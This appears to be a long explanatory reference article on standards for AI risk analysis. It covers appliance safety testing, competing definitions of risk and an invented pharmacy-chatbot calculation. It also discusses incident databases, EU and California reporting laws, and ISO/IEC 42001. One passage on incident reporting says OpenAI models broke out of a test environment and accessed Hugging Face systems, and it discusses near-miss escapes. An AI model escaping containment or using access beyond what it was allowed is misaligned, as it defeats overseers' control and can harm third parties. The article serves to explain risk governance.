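# Industrialising AI risk detection: the state of standards for AI risk analysis

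## What would it mean to industrialise AI risk detection?

AI risk analysis means finding out how an AI system could hurt people, how likely that is and how bad it would be. Developers, outside testers and regulators all do it, mostly with their own methods, measures and pass marks. In older safety fields, such as electrical goods testing, an engineer can apply a published method to an unfamiliar product and expect an engineer in another country to get much the same result. Here, "industrialised risk detection" means finding and analysing risk in that way, at scale, with shared and repeatable methods that can be independently checked.

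### How a laboratory tests a kettle

*Household and similar electrical appliances* (2024), a safety standard from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), covers electric kettles and other appliances that heat liquids. The tester fills the kettle to its rated capacity, closes the lid and switches it on. A table gives the largest permitted temperature rises for surfaces a user can touch, and a drawing shows the probe for measuring them. The standard also includes a spillage test, which uses salt solution for kettles, and tests of the handle's strength.

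The rest comes from a general part that covers all household appliances. Standards Malaysia's *Household and similar electrical appliances* (2005) reproduces an older edition of it in full. The tester places the appliance in a corner made of dull black plywood about 20 mm thick, as close to the walls as possible, runs it at 1.15 times its rated power, and measures temperatures with thermocouples whose wires are at most 0.3 mm thick. Starting from a room temperature of 25 °C, a handle that people hold only briefly may warm by up to 35 degrees if it is metal and up to 60 if it is plastic, rubber or wood. The current leaking to the outside of a portable, earthed appliance may not exceed 0.75 milliamps. IEC has since revised the general part, so today's limits may differ.

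The laboratory never has to work out how kettles injure people, because the committee that wrote the standard did that beforehand. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), usually known as Guide 51, is a guide for people who draft safety standards. It treats as critical the choice between having the committee assess the risk from specific, known hazards and leaving the manufacturer to find hazards and assess them. Kettle testing is cheap and routine because the committee assessed the risk itself, which it could do because kettles are much alike and their dangers are familiar.

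Even here, the routine has limits. An appliance can meet every requirement in the text and still fail if the examiner finds another feature that makes it less safe, and IEC generally does not take into account children playing with the appliance.

This example yields six criteria for industrialised risk detection. No standard defines the term, so the criteria are this reference's own, and others might reasonably split or merge them.

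1. Shared vocabulary. Assessors use the same word for the same thing. This is less trivial than it sounds: the French "risque", as Electropedia's *risk* (2013) points out, can also mean the source of the harm, which in English is a hazard.
2. Repeatable method. Two competent people who follow the written procedure do the same things to the product, down to the closed lid and the plywood.
3. Calibrated measurement. The tester knows how far the instrument can be wrong. The kettle standard relies on a separate standard for the tolerances of thermocouples.
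4. Agreed acceptance criteria. The pass mark exists before the test starts, and the manufacturer did not choose it alone.
5. Competent independent checkers. IEC certifies nothing itself and leaves that to independent bodies. IECEE's *An international system for mutual acceptance of test reports and certificates* describes the scheme under which such bodies accept each other's electrical safety reports, with "one product, one test, one mark" as the ideal; TÜV Rheinland, a certification company, counts more than 50 participating countries. Behind the checkers stand accreditation bodies, which check the checkers. Global ACI (2026), which took over from two older organisations on 1 January 2026, runs the arrangement by which accreditation bodies recognise one another's competence as equivalent.
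6. Feedback from incidents. News of injuries reaches the people who write the rules, in a form they can compare. The guidelines for RAPEX, the EU's rapid-alert system for dangerous products, sort injuries into four grades of severity, according to the risk lexicon of OPSS, the UK's product-safety regulator. The 2024 kettle standard added surface-temperature limits and handle tests, though its list of changes does not connect them to particular accidents.

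The marks depend on one another. A checker can do little with a precise measurement without a limit to compare it with, and that limit helps little if each laboratory measures differently.

### From hazard to residual risk

The basic vocabulary comes from Guide 51, which ISO/IEC reconfirmed in July 2025. Harm is injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm, and risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. Safety is freedom from risk that is not tolerable, so a "safe" product still carries some risk.

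For AI, the European standards committee CEN-CENELEC JTC 21 has changed the first of these definitions. Its draft standard, *AI Risk Management* (2026), also counts interference with fundamental rights as harm, and counts damage to property or the environment only where it can go on to affect people's health or rights. Reading someone's private data without consent is therefore a harm, because it interferes with their right to privacy, even if no further loss follows. The change matters because many AI systems, such as those that sort job applications, are unlikely to injure anyone physically.

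Take a chain of pharmacies that puts a chatbot on its website to answer questions about medicines. (The case and all its figures are invented.)

The first step is risk identification, which means finding, recognising and describing what could go wrong. One hazard is a false assurance that two medicines are safe to take together. Suppose a customer on a blood thinner asks whether she can also take ibuprofen, and the chatbot wrongly tells her yes. She is now exposed to the hazard, which Guide 51 calls a hazardous situation. The harm would be internal bleeding. The chain must also consider foreseeable misuse, such as a parent asking for a child's dose on a service meant for adults.

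Risk analysis works out how the risk arises and how large it is. Suppose the chatbot gets 200,000 questions a month and 1 in 100 comes from someone on a blood thinner asking about painkillers. It answers 1 in 200 of those wrongly, half of the people who get a wrong answer act on it, and 1 in 50 of those suffers a serious bleed:

200,000 × 1/100 × 1/200 × 1/2 × 1/50 = 0.1 serious injuries a month, or 1.2 a year.

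Risk evaluation compares that result with the acceptance criteria, the rules set in advance for how much risk is acceptable. If the chain had set a limit of one serious injury in ten years, the chatbot's risk is twelve times the limit. The chain therefore has to reduce the risk, for example with a filter that catches 95% of questions about blood thinners and passes them to a human pharmacist. The risk that remains, called the residual risk, is 0.06 injuries a year, or about one in seventeen years, which meets the criterion. The chain then has to repeat the analysis, because a filter can create new hazards. For example, a customer with an urgent question at midnight may now get no answer.

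Sources differ on whether risk analysis includes identification. Guide 51 and the European draft both include it. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) uses the other common layout, with separate stages for planning, identification, analysis, evaluation and mitigation.

The hard part of the example's calculation is establishing the inputs, especially the error rate, which depends on which questions the tester asks the chatbot and who marks the answers. A tougher set of questions might give 1 wrong answer in 20, which would mean twelve serious injuries a year, and the filter would no longer be enough. The table and the probe settle choices like these for a kettle. *The International AI Standards Landscape*, a March 2026 presentation by NIST, the US government's measurement agency, lists AI test datasets among the topics that need more scientific work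 before anyone can standardise them.

### Two meanings of "risk"

A second widely used definition can lead to the opposite conclusion about the same system. ISO's *Risk management* (ISO 31000), a general standard that offers guidelines for managing the risk organisations face, defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives. As Ziosi and colleagues note, this definition includes opportunities as well as losses.

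The chain's objectives are shorter telephone queues and lower costs. If the chatbot saves €3 million a year and the chain's insurer pays anything above the first €50,000 of an injury claim, one claim a year costs the chain less than 2% of the saving. Before the chain added its filter, a risk manager who measured against those objectives could have entered the chatbot as a low risk and been using the definition correctly. Under Guide 51, the risk from the same unfiltered chatbot is more than one serious customer injury a year, twelve times what the chain had called acceptable.

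The difference is clearest with insurance. ISO 31000 counts transferring a risk to someone else as a way of treating it. Ziosi and colleagues leave both transferring and accepting risk out of their own account because neither reduces harm. Insurance reduces what the chain stands to lose, but its customers bleed just as often. Conversely, if the chatbot gave a 90% discount code to anyone who asked, that would be a serious risk to the chain's objectives but no risk to anyone's health.

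ISO 31000 allows an organisation to make "no customer comes to serious harm" one of its objectives, and its definition of risk then mostly agrees with Guide 51's. ERA's *Risk* (2018), a glossary entry from the EU's railway agency, similarly finds its own harm-based definition close to the "effect of uncertainty" wording in ISO 45001, another ISO standard, since people often express such effects as consequences and likelihood anyway. But ISO 31000 leaves the choice of objectives to the organisation, while Guide 51 requires attention to harm. Standards writers have long separated safety from organisational risk. BSI's *Risk management vocabulary guidelines for use in standards* (2002), the British edition of an international risk vocabulary, already referred readers to Guide 51 for safety, and the scope of the European AI draft excludes "managing risk faced by organizations". ISO is now revising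 ISO 31000, and comments on the committee draft closed on 1 March 2026.

So when a company reports that it manages AI risk to a recognised standard, it is worth asking whose losses the standard counts.

### Requirements, guidance and the kinds of standard

Under ISO's definition, which NIST quotes, a standard must be based on consensus and approved by a recognised body. Even a good safety policy published by a developer meets neither condition.

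A requirement in a standard is something a product or an organisation can fail to meet. English-language standards mark requirements with "shall". In the general appliance standard, for example, appliances "shall not attain excessive temperatures in normal use", and the test for this follows immediately. Guidance, usually marked with "should", is advice that nobody can fail. ISO 31000 consists entirely of guidance. Even requirements bind only those who choose to follow the standard, unless a law or a contract makes compliance compulsory, as Standards Malaysia states for its own standards.

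A requirement can also prescribe a procedure without prescribing the result. The European draft requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but does not specify acceptable levels. A checker can confirm that the criteria exist and that the provider followed them, but this does not establish whether the criteria are strict enough.

Standards also differ in what they fix:

| Kind | What it fixes | What following it shows | Example |
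|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | The meaning of terms | Nothing about safety by itself | ISO/IEC 22989, AI concepts and terminology |
| Management-system | How an organisation runs its policies, roles and reviews | The organisation has a working system | ISO/IEC 42001, for organisations that make or use AI |
| Process | The steps of a task | Someone carried out the steps | *AI Risk Management*, the European draft |
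| Test-method | How to measure a property | The result is comparable with others | ISO/IEC 4213, performance metrics for classification and similar tasks |
| Product | What one type of product must withstand | This product met the limits | The kettle standard |

Only the product standard, in the last row, delivers what the kettle buyer gets, and it can do so because it draws on the terms, methods and tolerances set by the other kinds of standard. According to Ziosi and colleagues, most AI-specific risk standards were also developed for narrow systems, which do one job, before general-purpose AI, which can turn to almost any task, arrived. They give as examples ISO/IEC 42001 and ISO/IEC 23894, the general guidance on AI risk management.

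### Who writes the standards

ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, and IEC are federations of national standards bodies and committees. Their shared committee for AI, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, first met in April 2018. ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024) listed its chair and committee manager as coming from the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), and the heads of its working groups as coming from countries including Canada, Ireland, Japan, China, Britain and France. ANSI is a national body like Britain's BSI or Germany's DIN, and is the US member of ISO and, through the US National Committee, of IEC (ANSI, *ISO and IEC Publish Revised Guidance Document*, 2014).

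Europe has its own committee, CEN-CENELEC JTC 21, which cooperates with SC 42. CEN and CENELEC are the European counterparts of ISO and IEC, with members from 34 countries, including the United Kingdom and Türkiye. Once a European standard passes, every member must adopt it unaltered as a national standard, an obligation that international standards don't carry. JTC 21 wrote *AI Risk Management*, which is still a draft, at the European Commission's request to support the EU's AI Act. It sent the draft to the national members for comment in May 2026.

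The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is a US federal agency, not a standards body like ISO. It does measurement research and sends experts to committees such as SC 42, where government is one interested party among many. Its best-known document in this field, the AI Risk Management Framework, is voluntary guidance and not a standard in ISO's sense, although formal standards refer to it. NIST is also trying to speed up the formal process by writing early texts, which it calls zero drafts, collecting public comments on them and submitting the results to a standards body. The first two zero drafts cover the documentation of datasets and models, and the testing and evaluation of AI systems.

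## Why is AI risk still analysed case by case?

A committee could assess the risk of kettles once, for all manufacturers, because it knew what a kettle is for, which parts belong to one and how kettles injure people. A committee has no such knowledge of a general-purpose AI model, which companies build into many different products. Good records of past failures would partly make up for this, but most public records come from newspapers, and the companies with better data have few reasons to share it.

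### A product with no fixed purpose

An assessor who follows Guide 51 starts from the product's intended use. The pharmacy chain in the earlier example can say that its chatbot is meant to answer customers' questions about medicines. The company that developed the underlying model can't state a single intended use, because other customers use the same model to write software, mark essays or summarise court files. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework handles this variety with use-case profiles, which give guidance for one sector, such as finance or healthcare. A profile helps the pharmacy, but the developer would need one for every use its customers might think of. Ziosi and colleagues point out that what a model can do also depends on how people prompt it, which tools it can operate and what other software it works with.

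Some regulators try to shorten the work by sorting AI systems into classes, by sector or by level of risk. But a general-purpose model fits no single class, and companies may describe a product so that it falls into a class with lighter rules. EU law leaves some room for this. Under the recitals to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the AI Act in July 2026, an AI system has a safety function only if its intended purpose, "as determined by the provider", is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Two providers of much the same software may therefore be treated differently if one presents it as a convenience and the other as protection against injury.

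The system's boundary is also hard to define. If the chain connects its chatbot to customers' prescription records and lets it place orders, a wrong answer about ibuprofen can lead to an order for ibuprofen. An assessor could analyse the model alone, the chatbot, the chatbot with the records and ordering system, or all of these plus the pharmacist who takes the difficult questions. Each choice produces a different list of hazards. Ziosi and colleagues found little guidance on setting the boundary for systems built from several vendors' parts. There is no standard way to list what a system depends on, or who is responsible for the points where its parts meet, although some people have proposed an AI "bill of materials", a kind of parts list.

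Responsibility splits at the same points. Say one company trains the model, another turns it into a pharmacy chatbot and the chain runs it. ISO/IEC 42001, the management-system standard for AI, names roles such as producer, provider and customer. But Microsoft and Google are both producers and providers, and a customer who fine-tunes a model (trains it further for a particular job) has partly produced a new one. The injury calculation for the chatbot needs facts from all three companies. The developer knows most about how the model fails, the chatbot firm knows what its filter catches, and only the chain knows how many of its customers take blood thinners.

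Any analysis they produce together soon goes out of date. AI Frontiers' *AI Risk Management Can Learn a Lot From Other Industries* (2025), a guest commentary, observes that a new model arrives every few months and can quickly make earlier risk calculations obsolete. The pharmacy chain, for example, expected 0.06 serious injuries a year with its filter in place, against a limit of 0.1. If the developer swaps in a model that is better at nearly everything but gets 1 in 100 of the blood-thinner questions wrong instead of 1 in 200, the expected number rises to 0.12. The chatbot is then over the limit, although the chain has changed nothing. An analysis can also become outdated when the model stays the same, because users may later give it better tools or more computing time than the testers did.

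These obstacles are much smaller for the pharmacy chatbot than for the model inside it. A committee could plausibly write a shared method for chatbots that answer questions about medicines. But it can't analyse the model once and apply the result to every product built on it. Developers often assess a model early in its life, as Ziosi and colleagues note, while many serious harms appear only after other companies have built it into products and put them into wide use.

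### Counting failures from press reports

Risk assessors need some idea of how often things go wrong, and standards for AI risk management advise them to consult incident reports on similar systems. The AI Incident Database collects these reports and is modelled on the US Federal Aviation Administration's safety records and on FARS, the US register of fatal road crashes. Unlike those, it depends on the press. Booth (2026), writing in TIME, describes it as a crowd-sourced repository of media reports.

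By the end of July 2026, the database's incident numbers had reached 1618. Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* (2026) counted 148 new ones for May to July, compared with 108 for November 2025 to January 2026 and 101 for August to October 2025 in Atherton's earlier roundups. Yearly figures have also risen, from fewer than 100 incidents a year until 2022 to 362 in 2025, according to Stanford's AI Index, as cited by Globaia. Such totals keep changing even for past years, according to Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025). One incident that the database numbered between May and July 2026 was a June 2021 arrest in Maryland, which police allegedly based on a facial-recognition lead.

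Atherton warns against reading the rise as a measure of how dangerous AI is becoming, and gives Kosovo as an example. After reports of AI-generated videos around an election there, Atherton looked closely at the local press and then worked backwards through older cases. Judging by their titles, 15 of the 148 new incidents concern Kosovo. A country of fewer than two million people accounts for a tenth of the world's total mostly because Atherton searched there.

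A formula shows what is missing. Let N be the number of times people use some kind of AI system, p the chance that one use causes harm, and q the chance that a harm ends up in the database. The expected number of reports is then

R = N × p × q.

A risk analyst wants to know the rate of harm per use (p). The database supplies the number of reports (R), but nobody publishes the amount of use (N) or the share of harms that get reported (q). The quarterly count rose by about 47% between the August–October 2025 roundup and the one for May–July 2026, which is equally consistent with a fall or a rise in the rate of harm. Assuming reporting habits stayed the same, harm per use roughly halved if use tripled, but rose by almost half if use did not grow.

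Incident counts can't be used to rank risks either, because the share of incidents that gets reported differs from one kind of harm to another. A deepfake of a prime minister promoting an investment scheme attracts publicity. A woman who bleeds after taking ibuprofen on a chatbot's advice goes to hospital, where the doctor records a drug interaction and may never hear about the chatbot. Ziosi and colleagues likewise note that voluntary reports in general may capture the events that attract attention rather than the most likely or most severe ones. Atherton's groupings put 27 of the 148 new incidents under scams and impersonation and 11 under chatbots and self-harm, violence or similar personal risks. These counts don't show that the scams are more than twice as common.

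The *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, run by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, covers a wider range of events. It uses software to find and label events in the news, and it held about 19,565 of them in early December 2026. One entry, dated 2 December, is Elon Musk warning in interviews that AI could lead to human extinction. The software labelled this a hazard and gave the type of harm as physical death. The monitor uses "hazard" for any event that could plausibly lead to harm, whereas an interview is not a hazard in Guide 51's sense.

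The monitor can show incidents as a share of all AI news, which gives a rough denominator, and the OECD notes that this share has fallen. But a few weeks of heavy coverage of chip makers' profits would also lower the share, without reducing risk.

Incident databases are also hard to combine because they record different things about each incident. The OECD's *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* proposes a single set of 29 criteria for countries to adopt, with room for their own laws. The OECD began with 88 candidates, drawn from its scheme for classifying AI systems, its portal on product recalls, its own incident monitor and the AI Incident Database, and cut the list with the help of policymakers and AI experts. Countries that use the same criteria could pool their reports, but they still couldn't calculate an incident rate, because people fill in the reports only after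 something goes wrong and can't record in them how often AI systems are used without incident.

### What reporting laws add

Compulsory reporting should raise q, at least for the harms a law covers. In the EU, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* gives the text of the main rule: providers of high-risk AI systems must report serious incidents to the market surveillance authority, the national body that polices products. An incident is serious if it directly or indirectly leads to one of these outcomes:

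- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The provider normally has 15 days to report the incident after learning of it, 10 if someone has died, and 2 for the most disruptive cases. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) reported broad industry criticism that many terms in the definition are vague or undefined. The European Commission published draft guidance with a reporting template and took comments until 7 November 2025. The law firm Latham & Watkins expected the final version to apply from 2 August 2026, the original starting date for Article 73.

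By then, the EU's July 2026 amendment had postponed the high-risk obligations by 16 months for the uses in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment, and by 12 months for AI in the regulated products of Annex I, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the changes. The new dates are December 2027 and August 2028. Article 73 concerns only high-risk systems, so it will probably produce few reports before then. The amendment cites late standards as one reason for easing the rules. Those late standards have therefore helped to delay the collection of some of the failure data that standards writers need.

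Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, broadly the most capable models, must separately report serious incidents under Article 55. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by act legal, lists the deadlines: two days for disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach such as the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm. The provider then sends an update every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

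In a prominent case in July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment while the company was testing their cybersecurity skills, and got into some of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI told the public and the EU's AI Office. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the Act made this incident reportable but may not cover future ones. The definition of a serious incident suggests one possible gap, since a model that escapes without doing damage has not led to any of the listed harms. Safety engineers would still want to know about such a near miss. In late November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

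In the United States, California has gone furthest towards making developers report. Its law SB 53, from September 2025, requires developers of frontier models (the most capable ones) to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents (Moses, 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). Developers must normally report these incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) found that the bill lost safety and liability provisions after the technology industry lobbied, and that it became law before a New York bill on the same subject.

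On 18 September 2026, amid alarm over rogue AI incidents, Governor Newsom ordered California agencies to develop new AI safety plans. LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes the order as reviving parts of a bill he had vetoed two years earlier. Among other things, the order gave state agencies until 16 November to recommend ways to expand incident reporting. Two days after that deadline, the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced the state's next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight.

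A legal duty only works if someone recognises an incident when it happens. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) proposes eight criteria for deciding when to escalate an AI incident and tests them on ten real and constructed cases, ranging from cyberattacks to psychological harm and failures involving several AI agents. It finds that criteria designed in common ways systematically miss incidents. Ten cases can show that this happens but are too few to estimate how often.

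Some harms have no obvious moment at which to report them. Ziosi and colleagues cite the case of a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025, after months of separate chats in which ChatGPT gave harmful advice and mentioned suicide 1,275 times. A reporting rule based on discrete events could miss every one of those chats.

The laws and databases also define an incident differently. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, include events that could have caused harm but didn't. The OECD's monitor classifies those events as hazards, and the AI Act's definition excludes them. Wei and Heim identify seven dimensions in the design of a reporting system, including its policy goal and who submits the reports. No one can sensibly combine counts from two systems that differ on these dimensions.

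### Why companies keep their own methods

The missing N does exist, since developers know roughly how many conversations people have with their models. Anthropic and OpenAI have published some high-level, anonymised usage statistics, but Ziosi and colleagues find that companies disclose little overall about where and how people use their models. Matching incidents to usage would require the developer and the companies that build on its models to report both, broken down by type of use.

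Companies have understandable reasons to withhold information. A published failure can attract lawsuits and bad headlines, and a detailed account of how a model helped with a dangerous task may help the next person who tries it. Independent testers also need to keep their test questions secret, because a developer that sees them can train its model on them. Ziosi and colleagues call the need to protect both sides "mutual privacy" and consider it largely unexplored. This need makes it harder to give outside assessors enough access. Moses is more critical, arguing that companies' own risk reports consistently underestimate threats and leave out important information.

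Working in private, companies also develop their own terms. AI Frontiers criticises AI developers for relabelling risk assessment as "red-teaming" and "evaluations", but considers this confusing rather than a serious problem. That may be true within one company, but less so for an assessor who has to compare two. In cybersecurity, "threat modelling" means working out who might attack a system and how. In frontier AI, as Ziosi and colleagues point out, people sometimes use the same term for working out how the system might harm others. Two developers' threat models could therefore both be thorough yet cover none of the same dangers, if one describes how someone might steal the model and the other describes how the model might help people commit theft.

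Realistic evaluations are also slow and expensive, particularly when they need many qualified participants or a lot of computing power. Even the pharmacy's simple error rate would be expensive to measure. Establishing a rate of 1 in 200 to within about 20%, with the usual 95% confidence, would require a pharmacist to mark roughly 20,000 answers. At two minutes each, that is about 670 hours of work, and the developer's next update could make the result worthless. A question set shared by all pharmacies would spread the cost, but whoever builds it first pays for it and competitors benefit.

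The developer also bears only part of the harm. AI Frontiers notes that if a terrorist uses an AI system to make a biological weapon, society suffers, not just the system's developer. A company that considers only its own losses will therefore spend less on finding such risks than society would want.

### Thirty-nine open problems

Missing science only partly explains why AI risk is still analysed case by case, and Ziosi and colleagues tried to work out how much it explains. They reviewed the literature on each stage of risk management and compared current practice for frontier models with established standards. They list the open problems they found and identify who is best placed to work on each, but they don't propose solutions. An online repository is meant to keep the list current. The paper sorts the problems into three types.

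*Lack of scientific or technical consensus.* Machine unlearning is a family of techniques for removing dangerous abilities from a trained model. It suppresses them in most situations, but determined users can restore them with clever prompts or further training, and researchers have not agreed on how to make the removal last. The pharmacy could calculate its residual risk because it knew that its filter caught 95% of the relevant questions, but a developer that relies on unlearning has no comparable figure that it can expect to still hold after the next attack.

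AI fits poorly with established risk management frameworks, which usually have an organisation set its objectives early and then look for risks, though they also recommend revising the objectives later. For example, a developer might set the objective that its model should not help beginners break into computer networks, then find in testing that the model can break into networks by itself. The objective covered misuse by people, but the developer now also has to deal with what the model could do on its own. It can revise the objective, but if each new model brings surprises like this, it is unclear when anyone knows enough to set objectives in the first place.

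*Shortcomings in implementation.* The frameworks already include instructions to consider foreseeable misuse as well as intended use, but most organisations still don't list misuse scenarios systematically. For the pharmacy chatbot, much of this work requires no new science, only writing out cases such as the parent asking for a child's dose. Methods for doing this with the most capable models are less mature.

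Ziosi and colleagues attribute 18 of the 39 listed problems to misalignment, 12 to implementation and eight to a lack of consensus, and leave one unlabelled. By these labels, only about a fifth mainly require scientists to agree. That proportion is only a rough guide, because the labels are judgements, many of the misalignment problems would also take research to solve, and Ziosi and colleagues describe their list as illustrative. They also caution that a topic with few listed problems may be one that people don't yet understand well enough to describe.

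### Would standards freeze immature methods?

Some would say that case-by-case analysis is the right approach for now. A standard makes everyone work the same way, so if the method is wrong, everyone makes the same mistake and can still be certified. Companies that have built their processes around the standard will resist changing it, and committees are slow to revise. Ziosi and colleagues want more consensus, but many of their concerns support this view. They worry about "premature closure around simplified risk scores", and they cite Koessler and Schuett, two researchers on AI risk assessment, who warn that lists of known risks can look more complete than they are. They also question whether safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use, suit a technology that changes this fast, because such cases may create a false sense of safety.

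AI Frontiers argues that AI is less exceptional than it looks. Financial firms deal with risks that change within seconds, cybersecurity teams face opponents who adapt, large companies manage many unrelated risks at once, and environmental assessors weigh harms that fall on outsiders. Each field has methods that AI developers could borrow. The argument is persuasive on organisation, such as giving each risk a named owner and having the owners meet regularly, but weaker on measurement. A bank can see what it lost yesterday, whereas an AI developer may never learn that its model contributed to an injury.

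The strength of the objection depends on what the standard would specify. It is strong against standard tests and pass marks for the most capable models, and NIST's view that AI test datasets are not yet ready for standards supports it. It is much weaker against common terms, a common incident form or a common way of counting use. These don't commit anyone to a theory of how AI causes harm, and a committee can correct a badly chosen field on a form without making a whole industry redesign its products. Delaying them would also make tests and pass marks harder to develop. Those can only mature with data on how AI systems fail, and incidents that companies record today in incompatible formats, or don't record at all, will be hard to recover later.

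## What do the general AI management and risk standards require?

The general standards on AI risk prescribe hardly any methods, so the criticism that standards lock in immature methods mostly doesn't apply to them. They cover how a company organises its risk work, but the company chooses how it finds and measures risks and how much risk it accepts. The main documents are ISO/IEC 42001 on management systems, ISO/IEC 42005 on impact assessment, ISO/IEC 23894 on risk management and NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. Only ISO/IEC 42001 contains requirements, while the other three are guidance.

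### A management system for AI

ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023, and the first edition is still current. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024) reproduces its text unchanged. ISO/IEC 42001 also appears to have become a European standard, since the number of the Slovenian edition, SIST's *Information technology* (2026), includes "EN". However, following the standard is not enough to satisfy the AI Act.

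The standard uses a cycle called plan-do-check-act, as ISO's standards for quality management and information security do. A company plans how it will handle AI, does what it planned, checks the results and acts on what it finds. Seven clauses contain the requirements:

- Clause 4, context: the company decides what its management system covers and what its own role is, such as provider or customer.
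- Clause 5, leadership: top management adopts an AI policy and assigns responsibilities.
- Clause 6, planning: the company sets objectives and plans how to assess and treat risks.
- Clause 7, support: it provides money, competent people and orderly documents.
- Clause 8, operation: it carries out the planned assessments and treatments.
- Clause 9, performance evaluation: it monitors results, audits itself and reports to top management.
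- Clause 10, improvement: it corrects failures and looks for their causes.

Clauses 4 to 7 roughly cover planning, and clauses 8 to 10 cover doing, checking and acting. If the pharmacy chain's filter misses some questions about blood thinners because customers typed a brand name, clause 10 requires the chain to fix the filter, find out why it failed and check whether the same thing could happen elsewhere. The chain learns from its own failures this way, but clause 10 does not require it to tell other pharmacies with the same chatbot, or the committee that writes the standard.

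ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Management system* (2023) describes a way of managing AI risks across an organisation, "rather than looking at the details of specific AI applications", according to its catalogue page.

### What a company must do about risk

Clause 6.1 contains most of what ISO/IEC 42001 requires for finding and analysing risk. The company first sets criteria that separate acceptable risks from unacceptable ones. It then defines an assessment process that does the following:

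1. identifies risks that help or hinder the company's AI objectives
2. assesses the possible consequences for the company, for individuals and for societies
3. assesses the realistic likelihood of each risk, "where applicable"
4. gives each risk a level and compares it with the criteria
5. decides which risks to treat first

The company repeats the assessment at planned intervals and whenever something significant changes. For example, if a developer replaces the model in the pharmacy chain's chatbot, the chain should assess the risk again, but it can do this only if someone tells it about the change.

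A separate impact assessment covers what the system could do to individuals, groups and societies, including through foreseeable misuse. The company has to consider the results in its risk assessment, so it can't look only at its own costs. But the standard defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty", and a note to clause 6.1 leaves the company to adopt a "vision of risk" that suits its context. Guide 51's definition is one of the options, so a company that follows ISO/IEC 42001 can use either of the definitions that led to opposite conclusions about the pharmacy chatbot.

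The company must design its process so that repeated assessments "can produce consistent, valid and comparable results", which sounds much like industrialised risk detection. However, this applies only to one company's process, so the pharmacy's assessment this year must be comparable with last year's, but not necessarily with a competitor's. The standard also doesn't prescribe a technique, so companies can pick one from a catalogue such as IEC 31010 or invent their own.

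After assessing its risks, the company decides how to treat each one and compares its measures with the 38 reference controls in Annex A to check that it has not overlooked any it needs. The controls come in nine groups: policies, internal organisation, resources, impact assessment, the system's life cycle, data, information for interested parties, use, and relations with suppliers and customers. The company then writes a "statement of applicability", which lists the controls it needs and justifies including or leaving out each one. Finally, the designated management approves the treatment plan and accepts the residual risk.

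Most of the controls require the company to define, document or establish something. The testing control requires it to "define and document verification and validation measures" and specify criteria for using them, but doesn't set out what to test or what score to reach. Similarly, the data quality control requires the company to write its own requirements and make sure its data meet them. Annex B adds several pages of advice on carrying out the controls, but a company can depart from this advice without giving a reason.

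### The pharmacy's file

Suppose the chain wants its customer chatbot to conform to ISO/IEC 42001. The table shows the main records the chain would keep. The entries are invented and build on the earlier calculation.

| Record | Clause | What the chain writes |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | 4.3 | The website chatbot, but not the software that orders stock |
| AI policy | 5.2 | The chain obeys medicines law and keeps improving how it manages AI |
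| Risk assessment process | 6.1.2 | Pharmacists mark sample answers; the limit is one serious injury in ten years |
| Statement of applicability | 6.1.3 | Includes event logs; leaves out data preparation, because the chain trains no models |
| Evidence of competence | 7.2 | Qualifications of the pharmacists who mark the answers |
| Results of the risk assessment | 8.2 | 1.2 serious injuries a year without a filter |
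| Results of the treatment | 8.3 | 0.06 injuries a year with the filter, which the operations director accepts |
| Results of the impact assessment | 8.4 | Those at risk include people on blood thinners, and children whose parents ask about doses |
| Monitoring results | 9.1 | Error rate in a monthly sample of 500 answers |
| Internal audit and management review | 9.2, 9.3 | The marking is two months behind; the board pays for another pharmacist |
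| Failures and corrections | 10.2 | The filter missed brand names; the supplier added them |

An auditor could find faults in this file, such as a missing impact assessment, a marker with no pharmacy training or a residual risk that no manager had accepted. (A separate standard, ISO/IEC 42006, covers the bodies that audit for certification.) But the chain itself chose the figure in the third row. If it had properly adopted a limit of ten serious injuries a year, and no law forbade that, the file would still conform.

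Some of the entries are also weaker than they look. Measuring the error rate to within about 20% takes roughly 20,000 answers, but the chain samples only 500 a month, so it would struggle to notice if the rate doubled. The standard requires the chain to choose monitoring methods that "ensure valid results", but doesn't specify a sample size.

### How to assess an impact

ISO/IEC 42001 requires an impact assessment, and ISO/IEC 42005 gives advice on how to do one. ISO/IEC 42005 was published on 28 May 2025, is 39 pages long and applies to organisations of any size. Its final draft, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — AI system impact assessment* (2025), divides the work into eleven parts, the first six of which are preparation. The organisation documents its process, fits it in with its other management processes, decides when to do assessments, sets their scope, allocates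 responsibilities, and sets thresholds for sensitive uses, restricted uses and scales of impact. It then performs the assessment, analyses the results, records and reports them, gets them approved, and monitors and reviews them.

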